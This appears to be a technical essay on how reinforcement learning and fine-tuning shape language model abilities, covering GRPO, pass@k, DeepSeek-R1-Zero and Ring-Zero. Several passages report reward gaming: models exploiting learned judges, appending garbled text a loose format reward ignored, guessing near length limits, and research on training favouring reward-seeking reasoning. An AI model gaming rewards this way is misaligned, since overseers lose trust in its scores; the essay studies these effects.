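# How reward signals and fine-tuning objectives shape general capabilities in language models

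## Language models, rewards and general capabilities: the background

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers first train the network to predict a very large body of text. They then train it again, on far less material, by giving it example answers to imitate or by scoring the answers it produces. The first step supplies most of what the model knows, and researchers disagree about what the second adds. Training with rewards might build general reasoning that was absent before. It might instead only bring out reasoning the model had already learned from text prediction, or even suppress some of it in favour of whatever scores well. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the question as still under debate.

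If rewards only bring out skills a model already has, the initial training on text limits what the model can do, and a developer who wants a harder skill has to return to that training. If rewards can build new skills, more reward training should keep adding to what the model can do.

### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are chunks such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the sentence "Leiden is beautiful in summer." as an example. One common method splits it into seven tokens. "Leiden" becomes "Lei" and "den", and the other four words and the full stop are one token each. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026).

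Given a sequence of tokens, the network outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In Barolo's illustration, the words "The study found that" might be followed by "participants" with probability 8%, "women" with 6% and "students" with 3%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. During pretraining, the network makes this prediction at every position in the text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that token, which is about 2.5 if the next word was "participants" and 3.5 if it was "students". Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token.

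The system writes by drawing one token from the distribution, appending it to the text and repeating. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Much of the argument about rewards depends on this variation.

Pretraining produces a base model, which may contain a great deal of knowledge but continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why* that a base model given a question about the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since quiz questions tend to come in lists. Lambert (2025) shows a real case in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush but then goes on to mention the governor of Florida,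 an executive order and a plant-breeding convention. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, also names Bush, then gives his dates in office and stops.

### The usual order of training

Most developers now train language models in four stages: pretraining, mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Few publish the details, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and mid-training used 100 billion, followed by a shorter stage that taught the models to handle long documents. For the 32-billion-parameter model, these stages took about 47 days on the institute's cluster, while fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took about nine.

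Mid-training keeps the objective of predicting the next token but changes the text. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training (everything that comes after) whose data is more specialised than the general mix, such as code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions. One purpose is to prepare a model for training with rewards. The Olmo 3 mixture deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, and its developers still call the result a base model. A "base model" may therefore have already learned from many step-by-step solutions before it receives any reward, and anyone who claims that rewards created a habit of reasoning has to rule out mid-training as the source.

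In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the next stage, the model still predicts tokens, but it trains on example answers written by people or other models. It learns to reply to a question instead of extending it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt, and they call each complete sampled answer a rollout. A reward function gives each rollout a numerical score, and the training algorithm makes higher-scoring rollouts more likely, usually through some form of the policy gradient.

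SFT normally precedes RL because, as Verma stresses, a reward can strengthen only what the policy produces. If every attempt is malformed and scores zero, the algorithm has no better attempt to reinforce. Some researchers skip SFT and apply rewards directly to a base model, a procedure known as zero RL, partly to see what rewards achieve without demonstrations.

The later stages of training use relatively little compute, which has encouraged the view that they mostly draw out existing ability. Lambert calls this the elicitation theory of post-training. He cites the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, whose RL stage used 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. He thinks the theory is becoming less accurate as developers devote a growing share of their compute to RL, and expects it to keep holding only for lighter recipes. The compute ratio alone is weak evidence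 either way, since a short stage can still teach a model something if its signal is informative enough.

### Four kinds of training signal

Take a simple task: a train covers 180 kilometres in two and a half hours, and the model has to find its average speed.

For the train problem, a demonstration is a full solution, written by a person or another model, that ends with the answer, 72 kilometres per hour. SFT raises the probability of each token in the solution. The model therefore gets some information from every token, including those that set the phrasing and layout, which are irrelevant to the problem.

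To collect human preferences, developers ask a person to choose between two answers. If both answers to a math problem reach 72, one in two clear lines and the other after a page of rambling, the person picks the first. People cannot read every answer a model produces in a long training run, so developers commonly train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these choices and score the answers. Its scores are estimates of human preference, so an answer can score highly by sounding right even when it is wrong.

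Checking an answer is simpler. A program extracts the last number and returns 1 if it is 72 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs a set of tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The score is an outcome reward, meaning it depends only on the final result, so a muddled method that happens to reach 72 gets the same score as a sound one.

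A step score also covers the working. Suppose the model converts the time to 150 minutes, divides 180 by 150 to get 1.2 kilometres per minute, then multiplies by 60 and writes 62. An outcome reward would be 0 for the whole attempt. Process rewards for the three steps could be 1, 1 and 0, locating the error in the multiplication, but a person or another model must judge each step. Developers can also combine signals, such as by adding a small bonus for the right format or a penalty for length, which is known as reward shaping.

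Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that whether training brings out old skills or creates new ones depends on where the candidate answers came from and whether the model could already reach them, rather than on whether the method uses demonstrations or rewards. Demonstrations from a stronger model, or from a long search, can contain behaviour that the trained model would almost never have produced unaided. RL that stays close to its starting model may only make existing answers more frequent.

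### Chain of thought

A chain of thought is the series of steps that a model writes out before it gives an answer. Asked for 17 × 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. Writing out the steps helps because the network performs only a limited amount of computation for each token. The extra tokens allow more computation, and later predictions can use the intermediate results in the text. Many current models produce a long thinking trace first and then a separate, shorter answer for the user.

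Rewards can shape a model's chain of thought as well as its answer. The check on 408 covers only the final answer, but training then changes the probability of every token in the rollout, including the working. A model can therefore learn a different style of reasoning that nobody has written down. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists learning such "thinking actions" as one reason to prefer rewards to demonstrations, although SFT can also teach them when the examples contain thinking traces.

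### "General capability" and "emergence"

No single test measures general capability, so studies of reward training approximate it with performance across mathematics, code, science, planning, factual knowledge and instruction following. Ettinger and colleagues used a fairly typical set of tests: competition mathematics, logic puzzles, programming problems, graduate-level science questions, general knowledge, and prompts with precise requirements that a program can verify. Planning problems appear in other test suites.

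Broad testing matters because testing a model on mathematics after rewarding it for mathematics shows only whether the training worked on that subject. To find a general effect, researchers have to measure transfer, a change in skill on tasks outside the training. Transfer can be negative, and when a model loses a skill it had before the latest training, this is called forgetting. An average score over many subjects can hide forgetting, since a large gain in algebra will outweigh a small loss of factual recall.

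*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "emergence" in this literature. A skill may be called emergent because nobody trained the model for it directly, or because it appears suddenly as models or their training data grow, though how sudden these jumps are is disputed. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the most widely used definition is a version of the second, which counts an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Krakauer and colleagues prefer to reserve the word for cases where a network has also formed new, compressed internal representations, which is a much stricter test than a jump on a benchmark.

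Discussions of rewards rely heavily on the first meaning of "emergent". When a model rewarded only for correct answers starts to check its own work and abandon bad approaches, writers readily call the behaviour emergent because nobody directly taught it. But the base model may already have done the same thing in one of every fifty attempts. To find out whether the behaviour is new, researchers have to measure how often the base model shows it over many attempts.

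### Pass@k and a worked example

That measurement is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. For a set of problems, researchers average the result. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, the chance of being right first time. At large k the measure approximates coverage, the range of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts.

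In practice nobody knows p, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out that putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a biased estimate. Researchers therefore sample at least k answers, usually many more, and calculate the fraction of all possible groups of k that contain a correct one. With four samples, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs include the correct answer, so the pass@2 estimate is 0.5, whereas the formula would give 0.4375.

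A hypothetical test has two problems. A base model solves problem A with probability 0.5 and problem B with probability 0.02. After RL, the model solves A with probability 0.99 and never solves B.

| Attempts (k) | Base model, A | Base model, B | Base model, average | RL model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.020 | 0.260 | 0.495 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.078 | 0.508 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.276 | 0.638 | 0.500 |
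| 256 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.500 |

On a single attempt, the RL model looks nearly twice as good as the base model. By four attempts the base model is slightly ahead, and at 256 it solves almost every problem while the RL model still solves only half. Neither column shows the "true" ability. The RL model is the better choice for someone who asks once and needs the answer, and the base model is better for someone who can generate hundreds of candidates and check them reliably.

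### New skill, sharpening and loss

Problem A is an example of sharpening. The base model already solved it half the time, and training made success almost certain, which raised pass@1 without changing coverage. *NeuReasoner* (2026) describes the sharpened model as concentrating its probability on reasoning that the base model could already produce. Users benefit from the higher pass@1 because they rarely sample 256 answers to the same question.

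Problem B shows loss. Training removed a solution that the base model had found occasionally, and nothing in the pass@1 average gives this away.

To demonstrate a new skill, we would need a third problem, C, that the base model never solves, however often it tries, and that the RL model sometimes solves. Li and Liu observe that a zero chance of success is an idealisation, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to a vast number of token sequences. If the base model solves C once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 256 samples will miss it more than 97% of the time, and a test with 10,000 samples will find it about 63% of the time. Two papers could therefore disagree about whether the same training run created a skill or sharpened an existing one, because they drew different numbers of samples. Li and Liu define the boundary by what a model can reach within a stated budget of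 sampling and search, so any claim about new skills must specify k, the number of samples.

All three effects can occur in one training run. If a model becomes able to solve problem C but can no longer solve problem B, coverage over the whole set stays the same, and the change is visible only in the results for each problem.

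## How a reward changes a language model

A reward is a single number, which the training algorithm has to turn into changes to a language model's billions of parameters. How it does this affects what the model can learn from the reward.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes writing an answer as a series of choices. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. An outcome reward is zero after every token except the last. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even a ten-token answer has about 10^47 possible forms, so training can score only a tiny fraction of what the model could write.

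### One update

Suppose a model gets a math problem right about a quarter of the time. The algorithm samples eight rollouts from the current policy, and a program checks each final answer against the answer key, scoring two rollouts 1 and the other six 0. The algorithm subtracts a baseline from each score to get the advantage, which measures how much better or worse the rollout did than usual for this problem. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the two correct rollouts more probable and the six wrong ones less probable. A real update covers many prompts at once. The updated model then generates new rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

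### The policy gradient

Ronald Williams published the usual method for the last step in 1992, and papers on language models such as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) still cite him. Write π(y) for the probability that the model answers a prompt with rollout y, and R(y) for the score of that rollout. The average score is

J = Σ π(y) R(y)

where the sum runs over every possible answer. The gradient ∇J is the direction of parameter change that raises J fastest. Differentiating gives Σ R(y) ∇π(y), which nobody can compute because there are too many answers. But ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y), so

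∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y) = E[ R(y) ∇log π(y) ]

where E means the average over rollouts that the model samples. A handful of samples is enough for a noisy estimate. The term ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes rollout y more probable, and the score determines how far to go. The formula never differentiates R, which is why the reward can come from any program that returns a number.

Subtracting a constant baseline from R(y) does not change the average direction of the update. Probabilities sum to one, so the average of ∇log π(y) over the model's own samples is zero, and multiplying it by a constant still gives zero. The baseline makes the gradient estimate much less noisy.

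The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In the simplest methods, every token therefore gets the same advantage, including any that had nothing to do with the result. If a rollout contains a wrong step, corrects it and still reaches the right answer, the update reinforces the wrong step too. Over many rollouts this effect partly cancels out, because wrong steps are more common in failed attempts. Pan and colleagues attribute this difficulty, known as credit assignment, to sparse outcome rewards.

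### Comparing rollouts with each other

An earlier algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), normally trains a second network to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the other rollouts for the same prompt. For rollout i in a group of G,

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

where std is the standard deviation. In the example, two correct rollouts out of eight give a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Other results for a group of eight are as follows.

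| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none wrong |

A lone success gets a strong push upwards, and a lone failure gets an equally strong push downwards. Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation favours questions the model nearly always or almost never gets right. If we add up the sizes of all eight advantages, the division raises the total push of a group with one success from 44% to 66% of that of an evenly split group.

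A later algorithm called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, and another, DAPO, discards any group in which the standard deviation is zero.

### When a group gives no signal

If all eight rollouts are wrong, or all eight are right, every score equals the mean. The formula then divides zero by zero, so implementations such as *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to the standard deviation, which makes every advantage zero. The group takes as much computing time as any other, but its scores do not change the model.

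Losing the signal from problems that are already easy does little harm, but a model would need the signal from hard problems to learn a new skill. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the probability that a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. At a success rate of 0.1%, that probability falls to about 1.6%, so the algorithm would need an average of about 63 groups, or roughly 1,000 rollouts, to get one with a correct answer. Raising the group size to 64 would still leave about 94% of groups without one.

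GRPO gives a rare success a large weight. If only one rollout in a group of 16 is correct, it gets an advantage of +3.87, while each of the others gets −0.26. Whether a model improves on hard problems may therefore depend on a few lucky samples early in training.

### Limits on each step

Developers often take several gradient steps with one batch of rollouts, because sampling takes a lot of compute. After the first step, the rollouts no longer come from the current model. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it.

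GRPO also uses PPO's limit on this ratio. With a typical limit of 0.2, training stops reinforcing a token in a successful rollout once its probability has risen by 20%. A token that started at 0.50 can reach 0.60 from one batch, but a token that started at 0.01 can reach only about 0.012. The limit therefore allows the smallest absolute increases for rare tokens, which might lead the model to new solutions. *AgentMath* raises the upper limit for this reason, following DAPO.

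The KL penalty is a separate restraint that discourages the policy from moving far from a fixed reference model, usually the model at the start of RL. *DeepSeekMath* multiplies each token's gradient by the advantage plus β(π_ref / π − 1), where π_ref and π are the token's probabilities under the reference and current models and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the token's probability has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, the extra term is +β and pushes the probability back up. If it has risen from 0.2 to 0.4, the term is −β/2 and pushes it down. Some developers leave the penalty out to encourage exploration, as *AgentMath* does.

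### Where training would end up

With the KL penalty, the best possible policy has a simple form. For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the reference model's probability for answer y. Training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

while keeping the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

R(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − β − λ = 0

where λ is the multiplier that enforces the sum. Rearranging,

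π(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal policy is the old one with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential function of its reward and then rescaled.

With a reward of 1 or 0, every correct answer gets the same factor, exp(1/β), and every wrong answer gets a factor of 1. If β is 0.2, the factor for correct answers is about 148. A base model that succeeds with probability 0.01 then ends at

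0.01 × 148.4 / (0.01 × 148.4 + 0.99) ≈ 0.60

so a success rate of 1% becomes 60%. A starting rate of 0.1% becomes about 13%, and one of 0.01% becomes 1.5%. An answer with probability zero stays at zero, whatever its reward.

Two correct answers keep their relative probabilities, because the formula multiplies both by the same number. If the base model wrote a clumsy correct solution nine times as often as an elegant one, the ideal policy does too. As β shrinks towards zero, the policy approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed. This sharpening appears to support the view that rewards only bring out abilities the base model already has.

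The formula also predicts that training never lowers the success rate on any problem. Real training runs can lose solutions and diversity, so they must differ from the formula in important ways.

### Why the formula does not settle the question

The formula rules out only answers with a probability of exactly zero, and a language model's output function never returns zero (although developers may exclude improbable tokens when sampling). But the formula describes the best policy, and an algorithm that learns from samples may never find that policy if it depends on very improbable answers. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1, given that it got the earlier ones right. It will complete the solution once in ten billion attempts on average, and no training run samples that many rollouts for one problem.

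The factor of 148 applies to a fixed reference model, but updates can also compound. If developers replace the reference with the newly trained model and train again, the odds of success grow by another factor of 148. A success rate of one in a million would become 0.015% after one round, 2% after two and 77% after three. Training without a KL penalty also has no fixed stopping point. But the first round still requires a sampled success, which takes about a million rollouts at the initial rate.

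The derivation also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose training on easier problems raises the chance of getting each of the hard problem's ten steps right from 0.1 to 0.6. The chance of completing the whole solution rises from one in ten billion to 0.6%, even though the hard problem has not yet produced any reward. A group of 16 rollouts would now contain a success about 9% of the time, so GRPO could start learning from the hard problem itself. Curricula that start with easier problems rely on this effect. Because the parameters are shared, an update that helps with one prompt may also make a good answer to another less likely.

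To me the shared parameters look like the weakest point in the argument that rewards can only sharpen.

The formula is exact for one prompt on its own, but it doesn't describe how a success rate changes when the model trains on something else. People can disagree about whether the result counts as a new skill if the ten steps were all familiar and only the combination was new.

### How supervised fine-tuning differs

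In SFT, the update follows

∇log π(y*)

where y* is the example answer. This is the same term as in the policy gradient, with two changes. The text comes from a dataset instead of the model, and the multiplier is 1 for every token, where RL would use the advantage.

The first change matters more. Suppose the model gives the next token in a demonstration a probability of 0.001. In SFT, the push on that token's internal score is 1 minus its probability, or 0.999, close to the maximum. In RL, the model would first have to choose the token itself, which happens once in a thousand attempts, so even with an advantage of 1 the average push is only about 0.001. SFT therefore pushes hardest towards the tokens the model was least likely to write, which RL can barely affect.

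This makes SFT the more direct way to teach a model something it would never have tried. But SFT trains the model just as strongly to copy unfamiliar phrasing, and it gives the model no information about its own typical mistakes, because they are not in the dataset. During RL, the model samples these mistakes and training makes them less likely.

A reward also provides less information than a demonstration, which has information in every token. A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit per rollout, and only about 0.08 bits on average if the model succeeds 1% of the time.

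If developers sample rollouts from a model, keep the correct ones and fine-tune it on them, the first SFT step points, on average, in the same direction as a policy-gradient step with no baseline and a reward of 1 for correct rollouts and 0 for the rest. This fits Li and Liu's argument that where the candidate answers come from matters more than what the method is called.

### Which habits become more common

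Rewards for correct answers also change a model's other habits, such as how often it checks its work. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition (TSD), a formal framework for these side effects. Its team, which includes co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, wants to know which training pressures make some traits more common during RL. They are mainly concerned with misaligned traits, because a developer who knows which pressure favours such a trait can try to remove that pressure. Most arguments in the field have been qualitative, but TSD measures these pressures, and the team verified it in experiments on several RL pipelines and models.

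The reweighting formula illustrates one such pressure, separate from TSD itself. Suppose a model checks its work in 2% of rollouts, and succeeds 50% of the time when it checks and 30% when it does not. Assume also that every round brings new problems, so the model cannot memorise answers, and that training changes only how often it checks. The average reward is then 0.2 higher when it checks. With β at 0.2, the formula multiplies the odds of checking by exp(0.2/0.2), or about 2.7. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, checking rises from 2% of rollouts to 5% after one round and 75% after five.

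For small changes, a trait with frequency f grows at a rate proportional to f(1 − f) times the difference in average reward between rollouts with and without the trait. A rare trait therefore spreads slowly at first, even if it greatly increases the reward, and a trait that does not affect the reward does not spread in this simplified model.

A trait can be associated with higher reward without causing success. If a model uses bullet points mostly on easy problems, for example, bullet points will accompany high scores across the whole dataset. GRPO avoids this problem by comparing rollouts for the same prompt, but other misleading correlations can remain. If a model tends to write the word "clearly" when it has found the right method, training may reinforce the word along with the method.

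*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study a more worrying trait, reasoning that explicitly aims at getting a high reward. The hypothesis is that more diverse RL makes such reasoning more likely to emerge. In the toy model, reasoning of this kind can start with a low probability and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the diversity required by a roughly constant factor. How well the toy model describes real training runs is an empirical question.

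## Reasoning that appears when only the final answer is rewarded

Much of the argument about what rewards can teach goes back to one experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek tested whether a model could learn to reason without being shown how. Guo, Yang and colleagues report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) that the team trained DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning with GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning first. They suspected that demonstrations would hinder learning, because people often leave out the checking when they write up a solution.

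The team prompted the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, without advice on how to reason. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. Accuracy was scored by comparing the final answer with the answer key or, for code, by running a set of tests. The format score depended on whether the model had put its reasoning inside the markers. The team did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs. Training ran for 10,400 steps, and at each step the model wrote 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions. Every 400 steps the team replaced the reference model with the latest policy, so the KL penalty measured divergence from the starting model only during the first 400 steps.

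The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 competition problems with whole-number answers. Pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of several sampled answers raised the score to 86.7%. On MATH, an easier benchmark with problems sorted by difficulty, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. Accuracy on the three easiest levels reached 90–95% early and stayed there.

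Answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward had no term for length. The model also began to check its results and to try another approach when the first one failed. In one rollout from partway through training, it stops in the middle of an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again. The algebra before that point is correct, and the model first repeats it when it restarts, so the passage is better evidence that the model had started rechecking its work than that it had caught a mistake.

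In the supplement to the DeepSeek-R1 paper, the team counted ten reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that their total count was five to seven times as high late in training as at the start. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Such counts rise as answers get longer, even if the style stays the same. The spike also roughly coincided with a change at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens and both the score and the length of answers jumped. Some of the apparently spontaneous change in reasoning may therefore come from the extra room.

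R1-Zero's output was hard to read. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, probably because its pretraining data were mostly in those two languages. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, it scored 46.6%, while its base model scored 58.6%. For the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, the team trained the model on thousands of readable demonstrations before RL and added a reward for keeping to one language.

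### What the base models could already do

Guo and colleagues describe checking and reflection as emergent, but in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Zichen Liu and colleagues sampled from base models before any RL and found self-reflection already there, including in DeepSeek-V3 Base. Answers containing it were not reliably more accurate. Liu and colleagues also offered another explanation for why answers grow longer during training. GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defined it, divides each rollout's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 8,000 tokens therefore gets half the penalty per token of one with 4,000, so training can lengthen wrong answers without improving the reasoning.

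DeepSeek acknowledges in its supplement that the pretraining data contained a large amount of mathematics and code, including many examples of reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out copying from earlier reasoning models, the team applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This is good evidence that a model does not need traces from a reasoning model. But Qwen2-Math-7B could still have learned from the ordinary worked solutions found in any mathematical corpus.

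The team first tried a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they got longer. The team attributes this to limited capacity and recommends large models. But Qwen2-Math-7B, which also has about 7 billion parameters, did improve, so mathematical pretraining seems to matter as well as size.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) examines what a base model needs to improve its reasoning through RL. The researchers gave identical RL to Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already showed four habits that Llama mostly lacked: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.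 When the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on examples that contained these habits, it matched or exceeded Qwen's performance after RL. Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, as long as they showed the same habits.

The researchers then continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web text filtered to contain more of these habits, and Llama improved under RL much as Qwen had. This suggests that the original difference between the two models came largely from their pretraining data. RL also reinforces a useful habit slowly if the model rarely uses it at first, which would have slowed Llama's improvement.

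### Ring-Zero

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero RL to two base models from the Ling 2.5 family, with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters. As in R1-Zero, a rollout earned one point for a correct answer and one for the right format. When the problems became too hard for simple answer matching, another language model compared each answer with the reference answer.

Training had four stages. The first was RL from the base model, with a limit on answer length that started at 4,000 tokens and doubled every 800 steps until it reached 64,000. In the second, which the team calls self-distillation, they sampled several solutions to each problem from the trained model, kept the shortest correct one, had the model cut redundant passages, and fine-tuned the original base model on the shortened solutions. The third was another round of RL, which gave every answer equal weight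 regardless of length and dropped the KL penalty. The fourth sorted problems into three levels of difficulty, each with its own length limit and system prompt, so that users can choose how long the model reasons.

The scores below are pass@1 in per cent, averaged over 64 runs. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament.

| Model and stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2026 | HMMT Feb. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
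| 104B, first-stage RL | 71.2 | 65.3 | 50.3 |
| 104B, fine-tuned on solutions from an RL-trained expert | 86.2 | 78.0 | 62.6 |
| 1T, first-stage RL | 89.1 | 84.2 | 66.2 |
| 1T, self-distillation | 92.3 | 88.1 | 71.2 |
| 1T, second-stage RL | 93.5 | 92.5 | 78.1 |
| 1T, third-stage RL, longest setting | 93.2 | 91.4 | 78.4 |

The larger model reached its first-stage score in 3,600 steps, while the smaller one took 5,200 steps to reach a much lower score. Tang and colleagues conclude that scale limits how well a model can perform after zero RL. The gap between the two models is 18 points on AIME 2024 and 16 on HMMT February 2026, where both do worst, so the scores don't support the paper's claim that the gap widens on harder benchmarks. A larger base model would probably score higher before RL too, so the gap reflects pretraining as well as RL.

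The 104B model scored 71% on AIME 2024 after its own RL, but 86% after fine-tuning on solutions from an expert that had been through first-stage RL, so it was large enough to do much better than its own RL had made it. DeepSeek found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of RL and 72.6% after imitating DeepSeek-R1. In both cases, the smaller model could learn solutions that it had not found by sampling.

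A base model rarely writes long derivations, so finding them depends on improbable tokens. The first-stage algorithm therefore keeps learning from tokens that GRPO's limit would exclude. When Tang and colleagues compared four RL algorithms on the 104B model, those that put more weight on improbable tokens learned faster than GRPO but were less stable. Without a KL penalty, the reward eventually crashed.

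### Discovery, then sharpening

Tang and colleagues tracked pass@1024 to see whether RL added anything new. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They interpret the early rise as a discovery phase, in which the model begins to solve problems it couldn't solve before, and the rest as sharpening. If they are right, people who disagree about whether rewards expand a model's abilities may have been looking at different stages of training.

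The evidence is a single plot, in which pass@1024 rises and then levels off. The rise does not require a new skill, because 1,024 samples will usually miss a solution that the base model finds once in 10,000 attempts, and early training may only have made such solutions common enough to show up. The levelling off is also ambiguous, because pass@1024 stops rising once a model can solve nearly every problem in the test. Other experiments on pass@k give conflicting results and need a fuller comparison.

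Tang and colleagues themselves use "discovery" in this modest sense. They describe the early phase as unlocking abilities that were dormant after pretraining, and they call pretrained knowledge a "rigid upper bound" on what RL can reach. They argue that RL cannot invent a proof technique that is missing from the pretraining data. This is their judgement, since they did not measure it. Testing it would require controlling what the pretraining data contain, which is hardly possible with a trillion-parameter model trained on web text.

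### Side effects of the reward

Tang and colleagues ran their ablations, experiments that change one part of the training at a time, on the 104B model. One compared two format rewards. The looser one required only that the reasoning sit between its markers. With the looser one, answers quickly became longer while the reward stayed flat. The model was adding endless garbled text after its answer, which the reward did not penalise. The stricter one also required markers around the answer, followed immediately by the end-of-text token, and the problem disappeared.

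The team found that answers also kept getting longer on easy questions that the model answered correctly on the first attempt, where the extra length was no use. Doubling the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens made the average answer nearly twice as long but hardly improved the reward. The team attributes this growth to the first-stage loss, which adds up the contributions of all tokens and so gives a long correct answer more influence than a short one. When they divided the loss by length instead, answers stopped getting longer.

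Liu and colleagues blame that same division for making answers longer. Both findings can be right, because dividing by length favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones. The net effect would depend on how often the model succeeds.

The team had to add a hand-designed reward to get the 104B model to lay out its reasoning clearly and check its own work, but the trillion-parameter model learned to do both without such a reward. Tang and colleagues take this as support for the "bitter lesson", the view that general methods with enough computing power eventually outperform human design. They mention the comparison only in passing and give no measurements, so it is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores.

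The larger model also picked up phrases such as "brain fart" and "nailed it", probably from internet forums. It tends to abandon a derivation and guess when it nears what it treats as its length limit. The reward is enough to explain this behavior, which the team calls "context anxiety", because an unfinished answer scores nothing and a guess is sometimes right.

Another of their examples shows that an accuracy reward doesn't penalize mistakes in the reasoning when the final answer is correct. A bride stands at a church door while her father draws roses from a basket of ten red and ten white. She steps towards the church for each red rose and away for each white one. The problem asks for the probability that she goes in. The model first writes that she must get ten steps ahead, which would happen only if the first ten roses were all red, a chance of 1 in 184,756. Later it uses the right condition,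 that she is ahead at least once, and gives the correct answer of 10/11.

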